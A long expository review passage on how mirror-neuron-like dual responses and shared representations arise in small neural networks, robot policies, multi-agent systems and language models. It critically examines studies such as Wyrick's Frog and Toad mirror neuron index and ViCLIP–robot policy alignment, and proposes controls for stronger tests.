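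## Small networks in which dual-response units arise

In a small artificial network, a researcher can watch a dual-response unit form during training and inspect every connection that leads to it. Several groups built such networks in the early 2000s as models of the mirror system. *Mirror neurons and imitation* (Oztop, Kawato and Arbib, 2006) reviews these models, which produce a dual response in several ways.

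Jun Tani and colleagues trained a single network to predict both how a robot's joints will move and what its sensors will register. Each behaviour has a label, a short list of numbers. If the label stays fixed, the network generates the behaviour. When the robot watches someone else, the network adjusts the label until its predictions match the movement. The units that hold the label therefore end up with similar values whether the robot performs a behaviour or watches it.

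Borenstein and Ruppin (2005) simulated 200 agents with small networks over 2,000 generations, and the agents that chose the right actions most often had the most offspring. The best agents evolved the ability to learn by imitating a teacher. Some of their hidden units, which lie between a network's inputs and outputs, were active both when an agent watched the teacher perform an action and when it performed the same action itself. The researchers had not designed this dual response, but it is not very surprising, because the agents had to turn the sight of an action into the action itself, and a unit on that path could easily be active in both cases.

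Oztop and colleagues object that many of these models treat mirror neurons as machinery for imitation, even though macaques, which have these neurons, are not natural imitators. It is also doubtful that the neurons produce the monkey's actions. In 2001, Fogassi and colleagues temporarily silenced the part of F5 that contains mirror neurons, and the monkeys could still grasp objects, though more slowly.

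### How pairing produces a dual response

The simplest models use Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connection between two units whenever both are active. It is a basic form of the associative learning that Heyes proposes for monkeys. If m is the activity of a motor unit, v the activity of a visual unit and η a small learning rate, the connection w between them changes by:

Δw = η × m × v

Suppose a robot has a motor unit for grasping and two visual units, one for the sight of a hand grasping and one for the sight of a hand tearing paper. The motor unit becomes active if its input exceeds 0.5.

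1. Both connections to the motor unit start at 0, so the sight of somebody grasping has no effect on it.
2. The robot grasps a block and sees its own hand. The motor unit and the visual unit for grasping are both at 1. With η = 0.1, the connection between them grows by 0.1.
3. After six grasps, this connection is 0.6. The connection from the sight of tearing is still 0, because the robot has never seen tearing while it grasped.
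4. Another robot grasps a block. The visual unit goes to 1 and sends the motor unit an input of 0.6, which activates it although the robot is not moving.

The motor unit now has a dual response, but the robot has learned nothing about what grasping is for. Mismatched pairings, like those in the finger-training experiment, would have produced equally strong links.

Oztop, Kawato and Arbib (2013), in *Mirror neurons*, consider association a plausible mechanism but point out that it does not indicate what the neurons do for the animal. They argue that understanding an event must at least allow an animal to use it in planning its later behaviour, which requires circuits beyond the mirror neurons. They also note that simple association links a motor plan to a whole observed movement, whereas real mirror neurons often respond partway through, once it is clear which action is under way. Learning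 these links moment by moment is much harder than learning them for whole movements.

The fourth step also assumes that another robot's hand activates the same visual unit as the robot's own. This is built into some models. In a network that Oztop and Arbib published in 2002, the input describes the hand's position relative to the object, regardless of whose hand it is. After training on its own grasps, the network could often identify a grasp before the hand reached the object. When a movement began like a whole-hand grip and ended as a pinch, the units for both grips were active at first, and the pinch unit later became the more active. The network did learn to tell grasps apart, but its designers had already removed the difference between self and other from the input.

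### Learning to recognise a grasp from four sides

In *Grounding the meaning in sensorimotor cognition*, Rebrová (2013) addressed the problem of viewpoint with a model for the humanoid robot iCub. A simulated iCub first learned three kinds of grasp by trial and error. Each grasp produced a sequence of joint angles and a sequence of joint and fingertip positions from the viewpoint of the robot's camera. Two maps of artificial units then turned the sequences into patterns in which only a few units were active.

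Next, while the robot grasped, a learning algorithm formed two-way links between the motor pattern and the robot's own view of the movement. It then linked the same motor pattern to views from 90°, 180° and 270°, as if the robot were watching another robot perform the grasp. Rebrová counts a unit on the motor map as a mirror neuron if the sight of a grasp activates it.

The training required this result because the motor pattern was the target for every view. Rebrová made the additional views, which represented another robot, by rotating the recorded movements of the same robot, so the model did not have to handle an actor with a different body or speed.

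Another part of the model was meant to test whether motor information helps an observer recognise a grasp from any angle. In preliminary experiments, adding the motor pattern to the visual input was not enough to make a new map respond identically to all four views, so Rebrová added connections between the map's units.

In *Robotic Model of the Mirror Neuron System* (2024), Malinovská and Mišovský adapted the model to a smaller robot called NICO and replaced the algorithm that links the two maps. They recorded ten examples of each of three grasps. The table gives their best test results, which they call preliminary. It also gives the score that an output with no active units would get if accuracy were measured unit by unit.

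| | One viewpoint | Four viewpoints | Inactive output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor pattern to visual pattern | 99.6% | 90.6% | 91.7% |
| Visual pattern to motor pattern | 86.7% | 83.0% | 87.5% |

The last column matters because Malinovská and Mišovský do not say whether accuracy counts whole patterns or single units. Only 8 of the 64 motor units and 12 of the 144 visual units are active in each pattern, so an output with no active units would be correct for most units. The network learned the pairs well if the percentages count whole patterns, but if they count single units, three of the four results are slightly worse than this uninformative output would score.

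Even a perfect score would show only that the network can produce one pattern when given the pattern paired with it. The robot did not have to predict what a hand was reaching for, and it had not yet watched a human.

### The Frog and Toad game

Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, trained networks only to choose good moves in a game called Frog and Toad, without pairing the two conditions in this way. Wyrick hopes that an AI system that represents another's distress in the same way as its own might cooperate without relying entirely on external rules.

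In the game, two characters travel along a strip of 32 spaces. Crossing rough ground uses energy, and a character with none left stalls until it catches a fly or its partner helps it. When one character helps the other, the helper loses one unit of energy and its partner gains two. The strip scrolls only if both characters keep moving, so each has a reason to help the other.

A network receives 100 numbers that describe the state of the game, including the type of ground at each position, what the characters are doing and where the flies are. It has four outputs, one for each action Frog can take: hop, jump for a fly, leap five spaces or help Toad.

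Random play produced about six million game states, and a fixed rule labelled each one with roughly the best action for Frog. Wyrick trained networks in 50 configurations, with one to three hidden layers of 5 to 50 units, and saved more than 3,500 checkpoints (copies of a network at different stages of training).

### The mirror neuron index

To measure dual responses, Wyrick compares each unit's average activity in three kinds of game state: neither character is in distress, only Frog is, or only Toad is. The unit's score is the smaller of its two rises above the first average:

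score = min(rise when Frog is in distress, rise when Toad is in distress)

The index for a checkpoint is the sum of the scores divided by the number of units. Two invented units show how it works:

| | Neither | Frog only | Toad only | Rises | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 and 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Unit B | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.50 and 0.05 | 0.05 |

The index for this pair is (0.20 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.125. Unit B responds strongly to Frog's distress but contributes little because it barely responds to Toad's.

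The published examples of high-scoring checkpoints have indices from 0.01119 to 0.01228, and the low-scoring ones from 0.00026 to 0.00049. Wyrick examines one checkpoint in detail. It has two hidden layers of 17 units, an index of about 0.0054, and chose the labelled action in 92.1% of 100,000 test states. These are the average activities of six units in its first layer:

| Unit | Neither | Frog only | Toad only | Both |
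|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0.101 |
| 7 | 0.003 | 0.054 | 0.039 | 0.129 |
| 12 | 0.020 | 0.063 | 0.036 | 0.109 |
| 13 | 0.017 | 0.059 | 0.033 | 0.102 |
| 9 | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.074 | 0.011 |
| 11 | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.096 | 0.036 |

Wyrick identifies units 3, 7, 12 and 13 as mirror neuron candidates. Units 9 and 11 respond mainly when Toad alone is in distress, so the network also carries information about which character is in trouble.

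The published totals imply that the index counts the four outputs as well as the hidden units. The network above therefore has 38 units, and its index implies a total score of about 0.204. The first-layer units that rise in both conditions contribute only about 0.108. Nearly half of the total, or more, must come from the second layer or from the outputs, which are the network's preferences for each action.

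### Three circuits, traced but not tested

Wyrick follows the positive connections from the first layer to the outputs and describes three circuits:

- In the self-preservation circuit, all four mirror candidates feed one second-layer unit, which strongly favours leaping.
- In the tactical help circuit, units 9 and 11 feed a second unit, which favours helping.
- In the empathy-influenced help circuit, units 3, 12 and 13 join units 9 and 11 in feeding a third unit, which also favours helping.

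The name of the first circuit is hard to reconcile with the rules. Leaping uses a unit of energy, and a character with no energy can only jump for flies, so a stalled Frog cannot save itself by leaping.

In the third circuit, the three mirror candidates seem to contribute less than units 9 and 11, which respond mainly to Toad's distress. Multiplying each connection's weight by the rise in the unit's activity when Toad is in distress gives a rough estimate of that unit's contribution. For unit 3, this is 0.0549 × 0.0352, or about 0.0019. The mirror candidates together contribute about 0.0024, while units 9 and 11 contribute about 0.0067, nearly three-quarters of the extra input from these five units.

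Wyrick concludes that this circuit helps Toad by treating Toad's state as if it were the network's own. But Wyrick reports no ablation, so it is unclear whether the mirror candidates are needed for helping. If the estimate above is roughly right, Frog might still help Toad quite often without them.

### An untrained unit that passes the test

The way the game represents distress can produce a dual response before any learning. The code for hopping is 4 for Frog and 5 for Toad, but the code for distress is 9 for both. Suppose an untrained unit adds up the 32 numbers that describe what the characters are doing. The last column shows a version that subtracts 10 from the sum and outputs zero if the result is negative, the same kind of cut-off that the hidden units in Wyrick's networks use.

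| | Frog's code | Toad's code | Sum | Sum minus 10, or zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hopping | 4 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Frog in distress | 9 | 5 | 14 | 4 |
| Toad in distress | 4 | 9 | 13 | 3 |
| Both in distress | 9 | 9 | 18 | 8 |

The simple sum rises by 5 when Frog is in distress and by 4 when Toad is, so the unit scores 4 and counts as a mirror unit. It would also count as one if the characters had been jumping, leaping or helping, because these actions have codes 6, 7 and 8.

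The version with the cut-off resembles the published mirror candidates in several ways. It is silent when neither character is in distress, responds a little more to Frog's distress than to Toad's, and responds most when both are in distress. Its response to both, 8, is larger than the sum of the two separate responses. All four of Wyrick's candidates show the same pattern. For example, unit 7 rises by about 0.052 and 0.037 when only one character is in distress, and by 0.127 when both are.

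Wyrick explains the large response to joint distress differently. When both characters have the code 9, the network cannot identify Frog from the codes, and Wyrick argues that this uncertainty encourages a shared representation of self and other. That may be true, but a unit that adds up large numbers would respond in the same way. The comparison shows that the index does not distinguish a shared representation of distress from a sensitivity to high codes, though it does not prove that the trained units add up large numbers.

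The ground could cause a similar problem. Rough ground is coded 2 and solid ground 1, and characters lose energy on rough ground. If distress therefore tends to occur there, the activation of a unit that responds to terrain could also rise in both conditions.

### Comparing one network with another

The index also depends on the scale of a network's activity. If a researcher multiplies everything that feeds each hidden unit by 10 and divides the unit's outgoing connections by 10, the network makes exactly the same decisions, but the hidden units' activity and their combined score become ten times larger. The highest published index is about 47 times the lowest, and without a correction for scale it is impossible to tell how much of this difference is meaningful.

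One correction is to divide each rise by the unit's standard deviation when neither character is in distress, a measure of how much its activity normally varies. When Toad is in distress, units 3 and 7 rise by about 2.6 and 3.2 standard deviations. Units 12 and 13 rise by only about 0.5 and 0.6, which is much weaker evidence of a dual response.

The published high-scoring and low-scoring checkpoints also differ in skill. The high scorers have a loss (average error on new game states) of 0.054 to 0.059, and the low scorers have a loss of 0.077 to 0.081. The comparison may therefore be between networks that have learned the game reasonably well and networks that have not.

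In a training run that Wyrick plots, however, the index peaks early, when the loss falls below about 0.06, and then declines while the network continues to improve. Wyrick suggests that shared representations are richest when the network most needs to be flexible. Alternatively, the network may first learn that a 9 is important and only later learn to distinguish Frog's 9 from Toad's, in which case the decline would reflect a better understanding of the situation.

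### A state rather than an action

Distress in this game is a condition, not an action, and the network never produces it. The network receives information about both Frog's distress and Toad's in the same row of numbers. Even a genuine shared response would be closer to a common code for "somebody is in trouble" than to the response of a mirror neuron, which fires both when an animal grasps something and when it watches another do so.

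Researchers could still use the game to study actions, because the input also shows when Toad is leaping or helping. They could look for units that are active both when the network chooses to leap and when it sees Toad leap. This would be much closer to the original question about mirror neurons.

Wyrick acknowledges several limits of the study. The network has no agency or identity and does not know that it is an agent, so its distinction between self and other is only an abstraction that helps with the task. Energy loss is a stand-in for distress. The index needs testing on other tasks and networks, and the proposed theory of when mirror patterns emerge does not yet specify its mathematical functions.

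The study arguably has value despite these limits. The training did not explicitly require shared units, and the networks had to take account of both characters to choose the right action. Because the game is small, other researchers could check the results far more thoroughly than they could check a brain or a large language model. Wyrick also mentions a successful replication in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but gives no results from it.

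### Controls for a stronger test

A better version of the experiment would include the following controls:

- Calculate the index for untrained networks, and for networks trained on randomly shuffled labels. The properly trained networks should score clearly higher.
- Give every state its own on-or-off input, or assign the codes at random and train again. A response that depends on the number 9 should then disappear.
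- Compare pairs of game states that are identical except for which character is in distress, so that differences in terrain cannot affect the result.
- Divide each rise by the unit's standard deviation, leave out the output units, and compare checkpoints with similar losses.
- Train other networks on a game in which neither character needs its partner. Wyrick's theory predicts that fewer shared units will develop, whereas a response caused by the codes should remain.
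- Silence the mirror candidates, and separately the same number of other units, and compare how often Frog still helps Toad and how well it copes with its own distress.
- Test comprehension with combinations that the networks did not meet in training, such as a stalled Toad that can reach a fly and recover without help.

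## Robots and video models with shared representations

Robot policies that work from camera images are far larger than the networks in Wyrick's game, and researchers who study them rarely look for single dual-response units. They usually measure representation alignment instead, between a network that recognises actions and one that performs them, or between a single network's representations of human and robot recordings.

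### Two models and a shared space

*Embodied Representation Alignment with Mirror Neurons* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two existing models. One, ViCLIP, recognises actions in video. It turns each video and each sentence into a list of numbers, and training brings each video's list close to the list for the sentence that describes it. To recognise an action, the model picks the sentence whose list is closest to the video's.

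The other model, ARP, is a policy for a simulated robot arm. It receives camera images and a written instruction, then predicts the next key position of the gripper and whether the gripper should be open. A separate program plans the movement between these positions.

Both models worked on the same 18 tasks, which had 249 variations. For example, the instruction might name the top or bottom drawer, or the robot might have to put a ring on the azure or yellow spoke.

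The two models have no units in common, so no single unit can respond in both conditions. Zhu and colleagues therefore took the output u of ViCLIP's video network and the output e of the last block of the policy, and fitted a linear map to each:

z_u = T_u u and z_e = T_e e

Both maps output vectors of 1,024 numbers in a shared space. A contrastive loss trains them to place matching pairs close together and other pairs far apart. Closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

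Suppose three videos and three policy states have these invented similarities, with the matching pairs on the diagonal:

| | Policy: top drawer | Policy: bottom drawer | Policy: steak off grill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video: top drawer | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Video: bottom drawer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Video: steak off grill | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The loss for this batch comes from four steps:

1. Divide each similarity by a temperature, here 0.1, and take the exponential. The top row becomes 1,097, 2,981 and 2.7.
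2. Find the matching pair's share of the row. For the top drawer this is 1,097 / 4,080, or 0.27.
3. Take the negative logarithm of the share, which is 1.31. The other two rows give only 0.02 and 0.001 because their matching pairs already have nearly the whole share. The average for the rows is 0.44.
4. Do the same for the columns, which average 0.15, and take the mean of the two averages. The loss is 0.30.

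Most of the loss comes from the top-drawer video, which is closer to the policy state for the bottom drawer than to the one for the top drawer. If training raised the video's similarity to the top-drawer state to 0.9 and lowered its similarity to the bottom-drawer state to 0.5, the loss would fall to about 0.01.

### Alignment between separately trained models

Zhu and colleagues first kept both models fixed and trained only the two maps. They then checked whether, for each new example, the nearest item from the other model was the right match. In the table above, it is for two of the three videos and all three policy states, an average of 83%. The real models scored more than 60%. Alignment rose quickly early in the models' training, and it was higher for videos that ViCLIP recognised correctly and for tasks that the robot completed.

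This resemblance to a mirror system, which nobody designed, might come only from shared instructions. The researchers counted a video and a policy state as a match if they had the same instruction. The policy receives that instruction as input, and ViCLIP's training brings videos close to their instructions. Both models could therefore contain the instruction, and the maps might only be extracting it.

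The instruction alone could account for the whole result. After training on the robot tasks, ViCLIP chose the right instruction for 71.6% of the test videos. If the policy state were only a copy of the instruction, with no information about movement, matching videos to policy states would be the same problem as matching videos to instructions. A score of about 72% would then be possible, and the observed score is no higher than that.

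The link with success is also weaker evidence than it seems. When ViCLIP misrecognises a video, it has placed that video nearer to a wrong instruction than to the right one, so the video is probably also further from any policy state that contains the right instruction. Tasks also differ in difficulty: stacking blocks has 60 variations and opening a drawer has three, so block-stacking examples are probably harder both to complete and to match. Zhu and colleagues used equal numbers of successes and failures, but this does not make the two sets equally easy to match.

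A better test would change which wrong answers are available:

| Wrong answers in the matching test | Could the instruction alone give the right match? | Could the positions of the objects? |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with other instructions | Yes | Sometimes |
| Other episodes with the same instruction | No | Yes |
| Episodes with the same instruction and layout but a different grip | No | No |

Only the last test requires the models to share something about how the robot performs the action. Pairing each video with the policy state from the same episode does not by itself test for this, because most of the wrong answers will still come from episodes with other instructions.

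Withholding the instruction from the policy is difficult because a robot that can open any of three drawers needs the instruction to select one. A researcher could use scenes in which only one task is possible, but then both models could identify the task from the scene. A simpler check would be to replace the policy state with a numerical encoding of the instruction. If the matching score stayed the same, the policy state would be contributing nothing to it beyond the instruction.

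### Training the models together

Zhu and colleagues then trained both models at once, adding the contrastive loss to each model's usual training. Both improved, though not always on the same tasks. The table gives percentages of videos recognised and tasks completed:

| | Recognition, trained separately | Recognition, trained together | Manipulation, trained separately | Manipulation, trained together |
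|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 18 tasks | 71.6 | 74.9 | 85.3 | 88.8 |
| Sort shapes | 77.3 | 85.3 | 49.3 | 66.7 |
| Stack cups | 69.3 | 80.0 | 82.7 | 93.3 |
| Insert peg | 21.3 | 33.3 | 93.3 | 94.7 |
| Stack blocks | 38.7 | 37.3 | 56.0 | 72.0 |
| Slide block | 80.0 | 82.7 | 86.7 | 82.7 |

Recognition of the peg task rose by 12 points, while performance on it barely changed. For stacking blocks, performance rose by 16 points and recognition fell slightly. In the peg task, the robot almost always put the ring on the right spoke, but ViCLIP usually named the wrong instruction. This comparison favours the robot, however, because its policy is given the colour of the spoke, while ViCLIP has to work it out from the video.

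The researchers also varied what counted as a matching pair. Pairing by episode required the same recording, pairing by instruction required the same sentence, and pairing by class required only the same kind of task, so that opening the top drawer matched opening the bottom one. They tried each rule at three temperatures, and the averages are:

| | Recognition | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 71.6 | 85.3 |
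| By episode | 73.6 | 87.4 |
| By instruction | 75.6 | 87.5 |
| By class | 72.5 | 86.1 |

A video and a policy state from the same episode have the most in common, including the exact positions of the objects and the course of the action. If ViCLIP's improvement came from these details, pairing by episode should have helped it most. Pairing by instruction helped more, as one would expect if the benefit came mainly from the instruction. But pairing by instruction also gives each video a greater variety of partners, which often helps training.

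The improvements are probably real, since 17 of the 18 averages behind this table are higher than those of the models without alignment and the other is equal. They show that alignment can improve performance. To show that it helps because one model performs actions, the researchers would need to align ViCLIP with a model that does not, such as another network that encodes the instructions, and find a smaller gain.

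Even then, the result would not directly support the sensorimotor account, because the jointly trained ViCLIP recognises an action by comparing the video with the possible sentences, without running the policy. The policy may still have improved ViCLIP during training.

The recognition test also covers mainly the lowest grade of comprehension. Some instructions name a goal, such as putting money in a safe, but a video of a successful attempt shows the money in the safe at the end. A clip that stopped earlier, or in which the robot dropped the money on the way, would better test whether ViCLIP can identify the goal.

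### Agreement without understanding

Alignment measures whether two systems agree, but they can agree on something false. Mastrogiovanni (2026), in *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents*, analyses this in a simple theoretical case where two agents estimate when a moving object will reach a hand-off point.

Suppose the object will arrive after 10 seconds and both agents expect it after 12. Their shared error does no harm if they only need to move at the same time, but if they need to catch the object, both will fail. Now suppose one expects it after 9.5 seconds and the other after 10.5, and an error of up to a second is acceptable. Both will catch it even though they disagree.

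Comparing the two estimates cannot reveal a shared error, because adding two seconds to both leaves the difference unchanged. Mastrogiovanni shows that the agents need one more piece of information that ties an estimate to the object itself, such as seeing it pass a landmark. Similarly, a video model and a policy that both confuse maroon with red could align perfectly on the wrong colour. A separate test of comprehension can detect this kind of error, but an alignment score cannot.

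### Copying the movement or its effect

A robot that turns an observed action into one of its own can reveal more than an alignment score, because the action it chooses suggests what it has extracted from the observation. *Imitation and Mirror Systems in Robots through Deep Modality Blending Networks* (Seker, Ahmetoglu and colleagues, 2021) presents a network that turns observed actions into actions of a simulated arm.

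The arm performed 50 pushes and 50 grasps from different directions while a camera recorded the scene. One part of the network encoded the camera images and another encoded the joint angles. During training, the network combined the two codes in random proportions:

R = p × R_image + (1 − p) × R_joint

Here p is a new random number between 0 and 1 at each training step. When p is close to 1, the network must predict the joint angles almost entirely from the image, and when p is close to 0 it must do the reverse. By the end of training, an image and the joint angles from the same moment had nearly the same code.

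Unlike Rebrová's model, the network was never trained on views representing another robot. Seker and colleagues then showed it a single image of a second arm on another side of the table and had it generate a complete action of its own.

When the other robot pushed the object away from itself, the network generated an action that would move the object in the same direction. But when the other robot pulled the object towards itself, the network generated a pull towards its own side. This copied the movement but would move the object in the opposite direction, because the robots were facing each other.

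What the network copied also depended on how much of the other robot was visible. When the researchers removed everything except the gripper from the image of the pull, the network switched to reproducing the effect. When they restored the robot's base but not its arm, the network went back to copying the movement.

Seker and colleagues call copying the movement the true mirror response. Copying is poor evidence of comprehension if the goal was to bring the object to a particular side of the table. If the goal was to have the object for oneself, copying the pull would be right and reproducing the effect would be wrong. The setup does not distinguish these goals, but hiding an arm should not change its owner's goal. An observer that had identified the goal would give the same answer for all three versions of the image, so the network was probably responding to the image's appearance.

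The researchers ruled out the simplest explanation, that the network matched each input to the most similar training image. In two test cases, the training image with the most similar pixels came from an action that did not match the network's response, while the one with the most similar internal code came from an action that did.

They also trained ten copies of the full network and ten that used only images. Across the two cases, the full networks copied the movement in all 20 tests. The image-only networks did so in 10 of 20 and otherwise produced distorted pictures, some with the arm missing. Joint angles therefore made the response more reliable, but a motor representation was not necessary, since the image-only networks sometimes succeeded without one.

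### Robots that learn from people

Larger robot policies can learn from recordings of people, whose bodies differ much more from the robot's than another arm does. Many of them are vision-language-action models, which start from a network trained on images and text and learn to produce robot movements. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, added about 14 hours of human recordings to the training of one such model, π0.5. Each of their four tasks had something new that appeared only in the human recordings:

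| Task | New element | Score with robot data only | Score with human data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | Unfamiliar kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | Unfamiliar home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | Unfamiliar objects | 53% | 63% |
| Putting eggs in cartons | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The egg task is the most interesting for comprehension because the robot recordings showed eggs going into cartons but never being sorted, so the robot must have learned to sort them from people. It might have learned a general rule about colour, or only which eggs go in which carton. Changing the colours or swapping the cartons would help distinguish these possibilities.

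Models with little or no earlier robot training gained nothing from the human recordings, while those trained on many scenes and tasks gained a lot. In two-dimensional plots of the models' internal activity, human and robot examples formed separate groups after little earlier training and overlapped after more varied training. Kareer and colleagues suggest that this overlap makes the transfer possible. However, varied training might increase the overlap and improve transfer independently, and they did not test whether removing the overlap would reduce transfer.

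People wore cameras on their heads, and the researchers tracked their hands and converted the movements into the format used for the robot's grippers. The model learned to predict these movements from the wearer's viewpoint, treating the human recordings much like recordings from another robot. Its training didn't require it to interpret someone else's actions. A representation that covers human and robot hands in this setting is therefore shared between two ways of producing an action, rather than between producing an action and observing one.

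In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that robots can benefit from human recordings without this kind of overlap. They kept the robot data fixed and varied the amount of human recordings from 1% to 100% of a collection of about 1,850 hours. They compared a vision-language-action model with a world-action model, which predicts future video as well as actions.

| Change when human data rose from 1% to 100% | Vision-language-action model | World-action model |
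|---|---|---|
| Error in wrist position, real robot | −20.2% | −18.8% |
| Error in wrist position, simulated robot | −14.6% | −9.6% |
| Success in simulated kitchen tasks | 38.3% to 43.8% | 39.6% to 45.4% |
| Human and robot features | Moved closer together | No consistent change |

Both models improved, but human and robot features converged in only one of them. They did not converge in the world-action model, which had the higher success rates. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this model must represent whether a hand is human or robotic because it predicts video, where the two look different. Each success rate comes from only 240 attempts, so the gains amount to 13 and 14 more successes and could partly be due to chance. The steady fall in wrist error is stronger evidence of improvement. Predictions of wrist rotation and finger position did not consistently improve in either model.

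However, the measure of convergence is only the distance between the average human feature and the average robot feature, divided by the spread within each group. Suppose a feature is 1 when a person lifts and 2 when a person pushes, and 11 and 12 when a robot does the same. The averages are far apart, but the feature is one higher for a push than for a lift in both groups. The world-action model could therefore have a shared code for actions that this measure misses. Similar averages in the other model also do not prove that it represents the same action in the same way for humans and robots. Training a decoder to identify actions in human recordings and testing it on robot recordings would test this more directly.

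### Removing what interacting agents share

Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, removed the shared part of a representation in artificial agents playing a game of pursuit and measured what the agents could no longer do, which none of these robot studies did. They had already found a similar kind of shared activity in mice.

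The researchers recorded simultaneously from the prefrontal cortex of pairs of mice. For each pair of mice, they looked for a direction in each animal's neural activity such that activity along the two directions rose and fell together as strongly as possible. They then looked for further pairs of directions and kept those that were more strongly correlated than chance. Together, these shared directions accounted for about 30% of the variation in the activity of neurons that inhibit other cells and about 5% in neurons that excite them. When a barrier separated the mice, the researchers found no significant shared directions.

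In the game, a chaser tried to collide with an explorer, which tried to visit new tiles. Each had its own network of 256 units and could see only part of the arena. As the agents learned to interact, shared directions also appeared in their networks. Agents that were not rewarded for interacting had almost none, even when they received the same visual information, so similar input alone cannot explain the shared directions.

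The researchers then removed the ten strongest shared directions from the chaser's activity before it chose each move. This extends the ablation of a single feature to ten:

h′ = h − (v₁·h)v₁ − … − (v₁₀·h)v₁₀

The chaser collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view for less time and stayed further away. Removing a similar amount of random variation had no significant effect. The shared directions, or something that overlaps with them, therefore help cause the chasing.

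This is stronger evidence about cause than an alignment score, but the activity was correlated between two agents, a chaser and a fleeing explorer, whereas a dual response occurs within one system. For example, each network might have a unit that tracks the distance between the agents. Those two units would rise and fall together even if neither network represented what the other agent was trying to do.

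The shared directions carried information about the partner. In both mice and agents, the partner's behaviour explained more of the activity in the strongest shared direction than in the network as a whole. Chasers whose activity reflected the explorer's behaviour more strongly also achieved more collisions. But a chaser would do badly whether it lost track of the explorer's position or no longer understood the explorer's behaviour. The random control does not separate these cases, because random variation may have little influence on the chaser's moves. A stricter control would remove unshared directions that influence its moves as much as the shared ones do.

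*Active Electrosensing and Communication in MARL-trained Weakly Electric Fish Collectives* (2025) reports a similar pattern in simulated fish that sense each other's electrical pulses. The strongest shared direction was more correlated when two fish were close together, and shared activity almost disappeared beyond 100 cm. Disabling one electric sense also stopped the networks' activity from becoming more complex as the number of fish increased. This shows that the sense matters, but it does not isolate the effect of the shared activity.

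Some of the public claims go further than these experiments. UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior* quotes Weizhe Hong, who led the work on mice and agents, on "developing AI that can truly understand and engage in social interactions". The removal experiment tested only engagement, by measuring how well the chaser pursued its partner.

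To test understanding, researchers could give the chaser an extra output that predicts the explorer's next move, and train that output on recorded games in which the chaser only watches. They could then remove the shared directions while leaving the explorer's position available to the output. If the predictions became much worse, and there was less effect from removing equally influential directions that the agents do not share, the shared activity would be helping the chaser anticipate its partner.

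## Systems that recognise actions they cannot perform

A system that never performs an action cannot have a dual-response unit for it. If the system still understands the action, a dual response is not necessary for understanding. That would not settle how people understand actions, because people may depend on dual responses even if another system does not.

People born without arms are a near example of a system that recognises actions it cannot perform, but they still have motor systems for the rest of their bodies. Language models and video models have no bodies unless someone connects them to a robot.

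### What language models know about bodily experience

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four language models with people on about 4,442 English words. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images.

The human ratings came from two existing collections. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on features such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete they are. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience each concept through six senses and through actions of five body parts, such as the hand and arm or the foot and leg.

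The models received almost the same instructions as the people. But when asked how much they experienced a word by sensing or moving, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience it instead. A model could answer that question from facts about people.

Xu and colleagues then checked, for each feature, whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table shows how often they found no evidence that it did:

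| | GPT-4 | The other three models combined |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor features | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Sensory features | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Motor features | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

Overall, the successes fall from 16 of 28 to 4 of 24 to 2 of 20. The test is fairly lenient because one person's ratings are noisy, so a rater who always gave the average human answer would agree with individuals better than individuals agree with one another. This makes the models' failures on motor features more convincing.

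A second analysis compared the distances between words (for example, whether "pasta" is closer to "noodles" than to "roses"). In the two GPT models, these distances were much less human-like for motor features than for sensory ones. In the two Google models, this difference was not significant, so the last step of the decline is less certain than the first.

Training on images seems to help. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the features that human ratings tied most closely to vision. The strength of a feature's link to vision explained about 70% of the variation in improvement between features, compared with 26% for Gemini and PaLM. GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways too, but a general improvement would not obviously favour visual features.

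GPT-4 also did well on the hand and arm, the body part that matters most for grasping. Its ratings agreed with individual people's ratings somewhat more than people's ratings agreed with one another. A model without a body may therefore be able to learn some motor features.

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the remaining gap. People may rarely describe the motor side of an experience, or motor concepts may depend more on having a body. If the only problem is that text contains little of this information, larger models trained on more text might learn enough to close the gap.

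### Newer models

Models from 2026 have narrowed the gap in ratings without closing it. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, by having them rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions. The best model's average correlation with human ratings was about 0.76, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.89, and larger models generally did better. But self-motion was the only motor dimension, and the average can rise without much improvement on it.

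The same models did much worse when they had to choose what to mention. Chlapanis and colleagues gave them abstract nouns and asked them to list any related properties or situations, then sorted the answers into categories such as sensorimotor and social. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, while the human ceilings were above 0.9, and larger models were no better. The models produced roughly as many sensorimotor properties as people did, but often for different words. A model may therefore encode the connection people make between a concept and movement, but use it only when asked about movement directly.

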